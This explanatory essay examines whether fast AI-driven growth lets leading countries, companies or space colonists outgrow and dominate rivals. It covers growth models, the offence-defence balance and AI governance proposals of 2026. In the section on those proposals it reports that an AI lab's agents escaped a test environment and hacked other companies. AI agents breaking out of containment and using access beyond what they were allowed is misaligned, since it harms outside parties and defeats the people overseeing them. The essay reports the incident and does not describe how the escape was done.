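A bloc that outgrows the rest of the world would also set a precedent. Imagine 100 people who each own an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody starts. Forethought answers that a bloc might take the risk, or use AI to make a binding promise never to split again. It finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, because no group within it may ever find an equally strong cause that excludes the other members. And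 if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent a split, as long as it remains stronger than the people who own most of the machines.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI, either the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. It is unsure whether any country will make that effort. It thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls. Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

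### Could a small country with a head start do it?

A commenter on the essay who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves very rapidly, argued that Davidson had overestimated how much rivals would gain by copying the leader. People leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's technology is advancing a hundred times faster than normal, a copy that takes a year to make will be far out of date when it is finished. Once AI systems do all the sensitive work, few people will be left who could leak anything. The commenter concluded that a country as small as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, if there was no war or embargo.

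Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing does, because AI would do both. The critic agreed that this would be true if both sides had equally good AI, but argued that a follower six months behind would have much worse AI when it mattered most. Davidson accepted that such a gap could be far larger than any lead the United States had over China in the past seventy years. But he expected the burst of software progress to run out, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building up factories and robots took many more years, followers would still have time to catch up.

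In terms of the formula, they disagree about whether the copying lag shrinks as fast as the doubling time. If growth becomes a hundred times faster and the lag a hundred times shorter, gL is unchanged and the leader gains nothing from the faster growth. If the lag stays at six months, the leader's gain depends on how many doublings fit into those six months.

A country with 5% of world output must double its output 4.2 more times than everyone else to reach half of the total. If the rest of the world did not grow, the country would have to double its output every six weeks to get there in six months. At one doubling a year, the rate Davidson expects soon after AGI, those six months would raise its share to only about 7%. The critic thinks that factories and robots could soon double fast enough for the country to reach half in six months. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether they will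 double even every three months at that stage.

Another difficulty with the Israeli example is that an AI company in a small country would want to trade with the many firms abroad that have factories, workers and materials. Unless the company and the state acted as one, much of the growth would happen abroad, and the country would outgrow the world only if the company could do so by itself.

In the essay, Davidson had already considered a company that controlled all of the best AI. It would still need physical capital, and the world has about $400 trillion of it. If the company bought $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month to pass that total, reaching $512 trillion. A company could prevent copying more easily than a country could, since it decides for itself what to sell. But it would have to keep its monopoly and avoid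 government interference for all nine months. Davidson called this plausible but unlikely. After the exchange, he would still bet against it, but he thought it more plausible than before, because the nine months should start only when the software burst ends, and by then the company would have better AI and more experience of building robots.

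## Does selection stop once all resources are claimed?

No economy can keep doubling forever. A gap in growth rates can compound only while there are new resources to grow into, and once those run out, each actor's share may stay where it is. How much of its share a slow-growing actor has lost by then depends on how much growth is possible before the limit and on who gets the resources that nobody owns yet.

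### How far a handicap can compound

People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts (2 × 10^13), while the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Energy use could therefore grow by a factor of about 2 × 10^13, or 44 doublings, before it reached the Sun's full output. Suppose the faster of two actors grows by a factor G before the limit. An actor with a proportional handicap h grows by only G^(1 − h), so the odds between them shift by

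G/G^(1 − h) = G^h

| Proportional handicap | Shift in the odds | Final shares, from an equal start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 times | 95.5 to 4.5 |
| 5% | 4.6 times | 82 to 18 |
| 1% | 1.36 times | 58 to 42 |
| 0.1% | 1.03 times | 51 to 49 |

An actor with a 1% handicap keeps most of its initial share because growth stops after 44 doublings, whether those take four years or a thousand.

This is an original calculation that makes some strong assumptions. Size means energy use, the handicap stays the same, and both actors always find unclaimed sunlight to expand into. If both actors also learned to get a thousand times as much out of each unit of energy, the final shares would be about 98 to 2 for a 10% handicap and 59 to 41 for a 1% handicap. A shortage of materials or difficulty shedding waste heat could stop growth earlier and leave the slower actor with a larger share.

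With a fixed handicap, the slower actor's final share depends on the number of years before the limit is reached, not the number of doublings. Suppose an actor starts level with its rival but grows one percentage point a year more slowly. If the rival grows by 3% a year, reaching the limit takes more than a thousand years and leaves the slower actor with about 0.003% of the total. At one doubling a year, the limit comes after 44 years and the slower actor still has 39%. At one doubling a month, it has 49%. Very fast growth could therefore protect a community that spends a little of its capital every year, because the resources would run out before the spending had reduced its share much.

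### Who gets what nobody owns yet

A late start can set a country back more than slow growth. If each country has its own limit, a follower can catch up after the leader stops growing. But two countries that share one Sun also share a limit, so the later one may have no room left to grow. If both double every six months and one starts a year after the other, the earlier one will hold 80% of the total and the later one 20% when all the sunlight is claimed, and the later one will never catch up.

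Davidson makes a similar argument in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that took the rest would control more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources, and could plausibly then claim the resources beyond it.

He doesn't know whether a country with a modest lead could take nearly all the new resources. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of them, especially if the others realised that letting it take more would leave them at its mercy. But it might reassure them with a binding promise to respect their sovereignty, and the first to arrive might gain advantages nobody could match later. Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent, because a country whose better technology gave it 90% of world output for a time could claim 90% of the solar system and keep it after the others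 caught up.

The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a small head start might grow during construction of a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines mine asteroids to build collectors, which power more mining. In an earlier plan that the post draws on, gathering the material takes 31 years, but 99% of it arrives in the last four. In the post's own model, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second near the end of construction. If the first mover started with $500 million and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. The first mover could also build closer to the Sun and shade its rivals' collectors.

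Commenters on the post doubted that space would be decisive. One argued that nobody would give a rival a year's head start, because everyone with self-replicating machines would already be racing to expand on Earth. Another, apparently Davidson, guessed that Earth has so much room for growth that a leader could gain a decisive lead without going to space.

However, access to space may be very unequal. In a podcast episode introduced by Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, in November 2026, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Early arrivals could take scarce orbits, improve their machines through repeated attempts and use materials found in space instead of lifting them from Earth. The two also discuss whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space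 altogether, and how those rivals might respond by jamming, hacking or striking launch sites, at which point the competition would no longer be peaceful.

### A race to the stars

Outside the solar system, arriving first may matter more than growing fast. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models competition among colonists when nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star. In the model, colonists land at a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Each star goes to the first seed that lands. Colonists choose how long they stay, how fast their seeds fly and how well to protect them against dust and radiation. After enough generations, everyone at the frontier descends from colonists who made the choices needed to stay there.

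Hanson then asks how many colonies each frontier colony will found. The answer is

new colonies = seeds launched/seeds needed for one to survive

If more than one seed from each colony survived on average, some colonists could launch a little earlier, accept fewer descendants, and pull ahead of the rest. Their descendants would take over the frontier and have the same incentive to launch earlier, until the average fell to one. At a stable frontier, colonists have therefore given up all their surplus descendants for speed.

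Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind but kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. They would leave resources that take too long to exploit, and slower colonists with other preferences could take those later. Hanson admits he hardly considers this second wave. By his figures, if it moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover about half as much space.

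Hanson's model also requires many generations of colonists, technology that has stopped changing and no coordination between colonies. He later wrote that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era" (Hanson 2008).

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) found much less waste. Probes could cross the space between galaxies in a single journey, so selection would have few generations in which to act. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can usefully travel, and the resources needed to reach that speed are tiny compared with what the probes can claim.

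The division could still be extremely unequal. Suppose two groups start from the same place at the same time, and each can see what the other is doing. The richer group can send a slightly faster probe to every target the poorer one chooses, and so get everything. A very small advantage may be enough. Over a billion light-years, a probe travelling near the speed of light arrives about a year earlier if it is faster by one part in a billion.

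Shulman reached a much milder conclusion about small handicaps when comparing Eudaimonians with Locusts on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). The difference seems to arise because Shulman's two civilisations start in different places. Each is closer to many of the targets, so a tiny difference in speed matters only for targets about equally far from both. When both rivals set out from the solar system, the slower one has no head start on any target to protect it.

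A poorer group could still launch in secret, or concentrate its resources on a few targets and hope that the richer group doesn't notice. Once both can reach the highest practical speed, extra wealth no longer makes a group arrive earlier, and the winner depends partly on whose probe breaks down. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group flies straight to a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years to get there directly, but only 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. Sandberg notes that the richer group made a major mistake, since it could have claimed the nearby stars too.

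In Hanson's model, colonists who want to keep up with the frontier should stay at home until growth there begins to slow. Sandberg finds that delaying departure by a year is worthwhile if it allows even a tiny increase in speed, provided the journey is long enough. Competition to settle other stars may therefore start only after growth in the solar system has slowed, and whoever has the largest share at that point would begin with the advantage.

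### Can the first owners keep their claims?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. If a star system is far easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets it first can keep it. Giving each star to the first arrival would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Governments could agree on a fairer procedure, but MacAskill warns that it might be misguided. Owners could later trade stars or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

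That division could come soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill thinks the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting work early on a legal framework for property claims beyond Earth.

People who have thought about war in space disagree about whether the first owners could keep their resources. In the comments on Carlsmith's talk, one reader put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%. Things in space are far apart, and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so the first owner can defend its holdings with a small fraction of them, while an attacker would have to use far more.

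The same reader also made a major counterargument, that the most efficient large structures may be easy to hit because they cannot change course quickly enough to dodge. If an owner must give them up to be safe, the lost efficiency makes defence a much larger burden than the weapons alone. An actor that builds for safety would also grow more slowly than one that takes the risk.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge concludes in an analysis of war between galaxies that defence has the advantage, but finds the same weakness. Rob Wiblin, who presents the analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, imagines an attack from a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away. The attacker sees where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and its laser beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could still hit stars and the collectors around them, because their positions are predictable, but it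 would almost certainly miss a habitat that had been changing its orbit at random. Missiles can correct their course but fly more slowly, so the defender may have a quarter of a million years of warning and only has to push them slightly aside. Wiblin accepts that spreading out into moving habitats would use energy somewhat less efficiently than relying on fixed collectors.

These advantages depend on distance and on time to prepare. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that an established star system would need only about a fifth as many resources for defence as its attacker used for the attack. But it predicts that attackers would have the advantage in the first years of a colony, before the colonists have built any defences. Two actors that share the Sun would also be much closer together than in any of these estimates, and their collectors would be in predictable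 orbits. The case for lasting security is therefore strongest for owners who have already left the solar system.

An owner might also deter an attack by threatening to destroy what the attacker wants. Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are safe partly because an advanced civilisation could use up its own matter before an invader captured it. The threat would not deter an attacker who only wanted to destroy things. Carlsmith's commenter thought it about 40% likely that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a change in the basic state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If so, even an actor with a tiny share of resources could destroy everyone else's, and no local defence would help.

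### Selection inside settled borders

Suppose every star has an owner and no owner can take another's. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his argument, asked whether natural selection wouldn't still continue among immortal institutions with conflicting values. If growth has stopped, an actor that would have grown more slowly loses no more of its share that way, but it can still lose share by selling. If two owners each have half the sunlight, and one sells 1% of its remaining collectors to the other every year to pay for extra consumption, the seller will have 10% of the total after about 160 years. It could prevent this with a rule against selling, as long as later generations kept the rule.

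Competition could also continue among the people, companies and AI systems within each region. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Wei Dai suggested the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay that way for long, although he said it would take a model to find out.

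Hanson later distinguished two ways values might stop changing, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of an earlier book by MacAskill. A ruling power might fix its own values, which could be almost anything, and prevent any deviation. Or competition in a stable world might pick out the values that spread best, leaving only those that help their holders compete, whatever the first owners wanted.

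Secure owners could choose between these outcomes more freely than countries can today. Bostrom's worry about a single country that subsidises the good life no longer applies if its rivals have nothing left to expand into. One owner could ban practices that erode what it values while its neighbour allowed unlimited competition, and both could keep their stars. But the first owner would need a government strong enough to stop competition at home, which raises the same problem as world government on a smaller scale.

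MacAskill describes how such a government might keep its rules for a very long time. It could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it and give that AGI control over the police and the army. It could also store copies of the original AGI in several places and periodically load one to check whether its successors had drifted. People might also live indefinitely, or design their descendants to share their values. Owners who locked in their rules or values too early could make their moral mistakes permanent.

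Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly, and software that could last forever tends to decay. MacAskill's stored copies address part of this objection by giving later systems something fixed to check themselves against, but they cannot ensure that the people in charge will want to run the check or will accept the result.

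Hanson is also more afraid than MacAskill of giving a central power the job of regulating competition. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under continued competition. He does not expect any settlement to last forever. He thinks that in roughly a billion years, even a power that had long dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding aliens.

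## How long does security last when a rival keeps growing faster?

A slower-growing actor stays safe only as long as its defences can withstand its largest rival, and a rival that keeps growing faster will eventually pass any fixed limit. Suppose that an attacker must outspend a defender D times to win, and that both put the same fraction of their output into their armed forces. If they start at equal size and the growth gap is d, the faster one can win after

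t = ln(D)/d

years. With D at 10, the slower actor is safe for about 115 years if the gap is 2 percentage points a year, and for 11.5 years if it is 20 points. This is an original model, and a much simpler one than any real military balance.

| Attacker must outspend defender | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 20 points | Slower actor's share when security ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 55 years | 5.5 years | 25% |
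| 10 times | 115 years | 11.5 years | 9% |
| 100 times | 230 years | 23 years | 1% |

Making defence ten times stronger, by raising D from 10 to 100, only doubles the time a faster-growing rival needs to overwhelm an equal. Assadi writes that the more technology favours defence, the faster uneven growth would have to be before one actor could overwhelm the others. This also holds in the model, but the required speed rises slowly as D increases. To overwhelm an equal within twenty years, an attacker must outgrow it by 11.5 percentage points a year if D is 10, and by 23 if D is 100.

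With a proportional handicap of 10%, the rival must double about 33 times to become ten times as large as the slower actor. That takes about 770 years at 3% annual growth, but less than three years if the rival doubles every month. If D is 10, a follower that copies everything its rival does after a two-year delay is safe from that rival unless the rival doubles more often than about once every seven months.

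### What the model leaves out

A threatened actor can spend more of its output on defence. If it raises military spending from 2% of output to 10% while its rival stays at 2%, the rival needs an economy fifty times as large as the defender's, instead of ten times. If the rival's economy grows 2 percentage points a year faster, this extends security from 115 years to 196, or to 156 if the extra spending slows the defender's growth by half a point a year. The rival can also raise its own spending. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, a small army is enough to keep the peace when defence has a large advantage. States do worst when the offence-defence balance is in the middle of its range, where deterring an attack takes heavy spending and the wars that still happen are large.

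Alliances can make an actor more or less secure. If three equal communities keep their promises to defend one another, they gain another 55 years of security against a rival growing 2 percentage points a year faster. But if ten of eleven equal actors combine against the other one, it immediately faces ten times its own resources.

A rival that can afford to win may still not profit from attacking. If a community's wealth is worth five years of its output, its defences are worth half a year, and D is 10, an attacker must spend five years of the community's output to win. That is as much as it could seize, even if the fighting destroyed nothing. Growing larger doesn't help the attacker, because its size changes neither the cost of the attack nor the wealth it could seize. If D is 3, the attack costs only a year and a half of the community's output, so it is profitable as soon as the rival can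 afford it. This calculation would not deter a rival that attacks out of fear or ideology.

The model also treats D as a constant, so if an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, it should need $6 million against one who spends $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the ratio often changes as both sides spend more, first in the attacker's favour and then in the defender's. In one of their models, both sides search a system at random for software flaws, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable ones. If each finds five, it can expect 2.5, but if each finds eight, it can again expect only 1.6. If the defender finds all ten, the attacker has none to use, however much it spends.

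Invasions can follow the same pattern. Attackers concentrate on weak points until the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front. In 1940 the German army went around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

If this pattern is common, a slow-growing actor may become safer as its output rises, even while it falls further behind. But the software model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search. Missile defence may instead favour the attacker as both sides grow. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target and a ship fires two at every incoming missile. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, so an attack with ten missiles lands two or three and an attack with a hundred lands 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms might eventually benefit from larger numbers,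 though they are far from certain.

### Small actors that can still do great harm

If D were 10 and the two Koreas spent the same fraction of their output on their armed forces, the South could have overwhelmed the North when its economy became ten times as large. The South's economy is now about twenty times as large, but the North spends a far larger fraction of its output on its forces, and the two have defence treaties with China (the North) and the United States (the South). More importantly, the North does not have to match the South's spending, because its nuclear weapons and artillery would make even a successful invasion disastrous for the South. This is why the North has so much leverage for its size. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with only 5% of world output might have significant leverage over one with the other 95%.

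This kind of deterrence depends on whether enough weapons would survive a first strike, not on relative size. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that nuclear deterrence limits what a state can impose on others, even if its technology is far superior. They expect that AI will not give any country total dominance as long as each side can still retaliate.

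Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could let one power disarm its nuclear rivals. That power would have to disarm them almost completely. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of a hundred warheads still has a 63% chance of missing at least one, if the chances are independent. They may not be independent, because a method that finds one hidden submarine might find them all. Assadi mentions that deterrence could also fail if only one nuclear power could block missiles. That power might then be able to conquer the world without any large change in relative wealth.

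A breakthrough like this would end a small actor's security suddenly, and its timing can't be predicted from growth rates. Very fast growth still makes such a breakthrough more likely, because a rival two years ahead would then have much better technology.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Most recent evidence concerns computer networks, where a successful attack usually means theft or disruption rather than conquest. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to help attackers more in the near term because it speeds up the search for targets and flaws, while repairs still require people in different teams to coordinate and avoid breaking anything. In the longer term, AI could give defenders the advantage if they keep investing and working together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not predict which side AI will favor, and says the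 balance depends partly on who gets access to the best models, which research is funded and what standards AI tools must meet.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared AI attackers and defenders in live contests. When defenders had to keep their services running, their success rate did not differ significantly from the rate at which attackers broke in. This counts against the idea that attackers always win, but it does not prove that the two sides are equal. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether a single balance is worth defining, since the term could refer to how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or how difficult they are.

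Reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggest that old weaknesses matter more than new attacks. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the centre's 2026 review covered 337 incidents, and most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses. None of the AI use it observed had made a new class of attack possible. But in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the centre's head, Richard Horne, warns of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, because attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale. He blames decades of underspending.

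An organisation's ability to afford good defences may therefore matter as much as whether the technology favours attackers or defenders. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, and poorer ones to fall behind and become more attractive targets. An analysis in Lawfare concludes that automation makes the least difference when state-backed attackers target large, wealthy organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that a defensive advantage helps only organisations that invest in defence.

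The evidence suggests that AI currently helps attackers against neglected systems, but it does not show that AI makes a well-defended state easy to conquer, or settle who will benefit in the long run. Because good defences are linked to resources, a secure actor's D may fall as its share does. If D starts at 10 and falls by 1% each time the rival's relative size rises by 1%, then with a growth gap of 2 percentage points, security lasts about 58 years instead of 115.

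### What a smaller share costs

If the defences hold, the slower actor loses only its share of combined output. If it grows at 1% a year and its rival at 3%, its share is about 9% after 115 years, but it produces more than three times as much as it did at the start. If its population hasn't grown, its people can live far better than their great-grandparents did. They could still become poorer in some respects if they depend on something scarce, such as imported minerals, because richer foreigners can always outbid them for it. A community that owns enough land and energy for its own needs is less vulnerable to this.

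Goods whose value depends on rank are different, because growth cannot let more people rank first. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. No amount of absolute growth satisfies that wish if the rival grows faster. But the loss depends on whom people compare themselves with. Someone who wants the finest garden in the village loses nothing when a distant country becomes richer.

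An actor with a smaller share also tends to have less influence over common rules, even without formal votes. For example, a manufacturer that sells to both actors will usually design its products for the larger market. Where the majority decides, Forethought warns that it could ban something that a minority values highly, even if the majority barely cares about it. Strong borders will not protect a community from such a ban if its way of life depends on permission to use a shared radio band or orbit.

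A slower-growing actor's share of resources that nobody owns yet depends on when they are divided. If two actors divide the Sun's output in proportion to their economies, the slower one gets half at the start but only 9% after 115 years. Even 9% is more than a trillion times the energy that humanity uses now, but if the division is permanent, the slower actor will never recover the 41% of the Sun's output that it lost by waiting.

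### When a small share is enough

Whether 9% is enough depends on how much an actor's aims benefit from more resources. Suppose total resources grow a billionfold, which is about 30 doublings, while an actor's share falls from 50% to 9%. Its own resources then double about 27 times instead of 30. If it values each doubling equally, it loses only about 8% of what it would have gained by keeping its 50% share. If it wants to create as many happy lives as possible, and each requires the same resources, it can create 82% fewer than it could have with a 50% share.

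Aims that are easy to satisfy therefore take few resources to protect. Health, comfort, friendship and the survival of a culture require some resources, but after a certain point more add little. Forethought gives the example of a majority that wants a pleasant future of a familiar kind and a smaller group that wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the smaller group all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Forethought concludes that even a small fraction of all resources could achieve a nearly ideal future by the standards of such easily satisfied views. This is a strong argument that many communities could accept a small share, if that share is secure.

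However, aims that scale with resources may become more common as people grow richer. Forethought expects that once people have satisfied their ordinary wants, they will spend most further wealth on whatever they still want more of, which could be helping others but could equally be extra centuries of bliss, more copies of themselves or galaxies to collect. Today's billionaires offer little evidence that wealth leads mainly to altruism, since they own around $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what they would earn at a 5% return. So a community that is content with a small share now might have descendants who regret it.

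Other aims concern what happens on other people's territory. A community that wants no animal anywhere to suffer cannot achieve this by protecting its own valley, however modest its other needs. A larger rival could also exploit its concern. In one of Forethought's examples, Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her resources. Bob's defences don't help, because Alice can carry out the threat without crossing his border.

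## Can agreements be reached before the shares have shifted?

If a slower-growing actor wants a say in how its rivals behave, or a share of what nobody owns yet, it needs their agreement before they grow so large that they no longer have a reason to offer it much.

### What to agree on, and who has to sign

An agreement could ban a practice that gives a competitive advantage but that few people want. It could also limit growth, fix each party's share or divide unclaimed resources.

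A ban eventually has to cover everyone who could use the practice on a large scale, but it can start without some of them. Suppose actors with 99% of world output give up a practice and the remaining 1% keep it. If the practice adds one percentage point to yearly growth, the holdouts will take 460 years to reach half of world output, so the others have generations to persuade them. If it adds 20 points, the holdouts will take only 23 years.

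A limit on growth needs the agreement of those who would otherwise exceed it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that countries could agree to build only a certain number of chips or power stations a year. Such a limit stops growth from compounding. If one country has 200 power stations and another has 100, and each may add ten a year, the smaller country's share of the total rises from a third to 43% in twenty years, so the larger country would probably demand a larger quota.

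Actors could also keep their shares constant through regular payments from the faster-growing to the slower-growing. If two equal actors grow at 3% and 1% a year, the faster one must hand over 1% of its wealth every year to keep them level, or 10% if they grow at 21% and 1%. They could instead swap property at the start, so that each owned half of the other's companies and a boom in either country enriched both. The swap would not help an actor that falls behind because it spends more, since it would spend the extra income too. A fast-growing outsider would still reduce the shares of both.

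Dividing unclaimed resources requires the consent of everyone who could reach them, but perhaps only once, because each owner can then defend its own part. The parties could also agree to leave the resources alone for now. Forethought suggests restrictions on claiming resources in space that take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

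Delaying expansion into space would also limit how far a handicap can compound. Humanity could multiply its energy use perhaps ten thousand times using only the sunlight that reaches Earth, compared with 20 trillion times using the Sun's whole output. An actor that started level with its rival and had a 10% proportional handicap would end up with about 28% of the total after the smaller increase, instead of less than 5% after the larger one.

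### How long agreements have taken

The table below shows how long five agreements took to go from first formal proposal to entry into force. The last two columns show the share of two countries' combined output that the slower-growing one would have after that time, if they started equal and the other grew 2 or 20 percentage points a year faster.

| Agreement | Proposed | In force | Time | Share left, 2-point gap | Share left, 20-point gap |
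|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2021 | 2024 | 3.3 years | 48% | 34% |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 1981 | 1989 | 8 years | 46% | 17% |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1970 | 11 years | 44% | 9% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1997 | 17 years | 42% | 3% |
| Law of the Sea Convention | 1967 | 1994 | 27 years | 37% | 0.4% |

The starting dates are debatable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is timed from Ireland's first proposal at the United Nations to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Diplomats had discussed chemical weapons for more than a decade before a working group in Geneva took up a full ban in 1980.

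If two sides start with equal shares and their annual growth rates differ by 2 percentage points, the slower side loses about half a percentage point of share a year. Even if an agreement took as long as the Law of the Sea, that side would still have more than a third. With a 20-point gap, it has about 12% after ten years. The slower side's share falls from 50% to 45% once its rival has accumulated roughly 20 points of extra growth, which takes ten years at a gap of 2 points, one year at 20 and less than eleven weeks at 100.

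The EU moved fastest because it already had institutions that could make law for all its members. Secure actors with no authority above them have to rely on treaties. Even the EU gave companies two more years before most of the Act's duties were to apply.

The Law of the Sea Convention is the closest precedent for dividing unclaimed resources, since it declares the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. As ITLOS's *The Tribunal* recounts, Malta's ambassador called for an international regime over the seabed in 1967. Governments convened a conference in 1973, negotiated for nine years and took twelve more to bring the convention into force. Several industrial countries, led by the United States, had objected to its seabed mining rules, which governments rewrote in 1994. The countries best able to mine the seabed thus got better terms by holding out, and the United States still did not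 join. Nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially at the time, so the delay did the other countries little harm.

Countries can move faster when they face a visible common danger. According to the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer*, early talks were difficult because governments did not understand the risk and doubted the science and the available technology. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on binding cuts two years later and brought them into force 15 months after that.

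They also had substitutes for the chemicals they were restricting. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025) concludes that the protocol would have failed without these substitutes. A practice that makes its users grow faster is harder to give up, because if an equally good substitute existed, actors who went without the practice would not be at a disadvantage, even without a treaty.

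### The AI proposals of 2026

In July 2026, AI companies had a warning somewhat like the discovery of the ozone hole. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they wanted to be able to coordinate later and did not ask for a slowdown now.

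The first agreement came within about two months. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes an accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September. The accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as safety audits, so the signers gave up little by moving quickly. Companies that go further and agree among themselves to slow down may also face antitrust risk. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offers advice on reducing it.

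Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants binding rules. In November he proposed that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted its own wait, but it lasts only 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

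Under a 90-day wait, a chain in which each model builds the next could have at most four links a year. The rule hardly matters if generations would otherwise be a year apart, but it slows the chain to about a quarter of its speed if they would be a month apart. It therefore limits growth much only when growth is extreme. The limit is incomplete because older models could keep doing research during the wait.

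How much share a company loses through such a wait depends on whether its rivals wait too. Suppose two equal companies double in size every six months, and one of them stops growing for 90 days. Its share falls from 50% to just over 41%. If they double every month, it falls to about 11%. Amodei's proposal would set a company back less than this, since it restricts only one use of a new model. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and a wait with every new generation could use up much of that lead. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports coordination with China on safety but calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

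The draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan US bill, would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would let a government agency require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. The government's power to order emergency halts would begin almost immediately, but most measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI systems will have surpassed the best human researchers by then.

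The bill may not pass at all. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI law could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

With a gap of 2 points, the slower of two equals loses less than one percentage point of share during an 18-month delay. With a gap of 20 points it ends up with 43%, and with a gap of 100 points, 18%. These proposals also concern companies that a government can force to comply. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States and also calls for international agreements. Those agreements would have to go through the slower process of making treaties.

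### Why a deal that benefits everyone can fail

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, when a bargain that reflected their chances of winning would spare both the losses of a war. Assadi applies two of Fearon's answers to coordination in general. Coordination may fail because the parties have different information about how strong they are, or because they have no way to bind themselves to what they agree.

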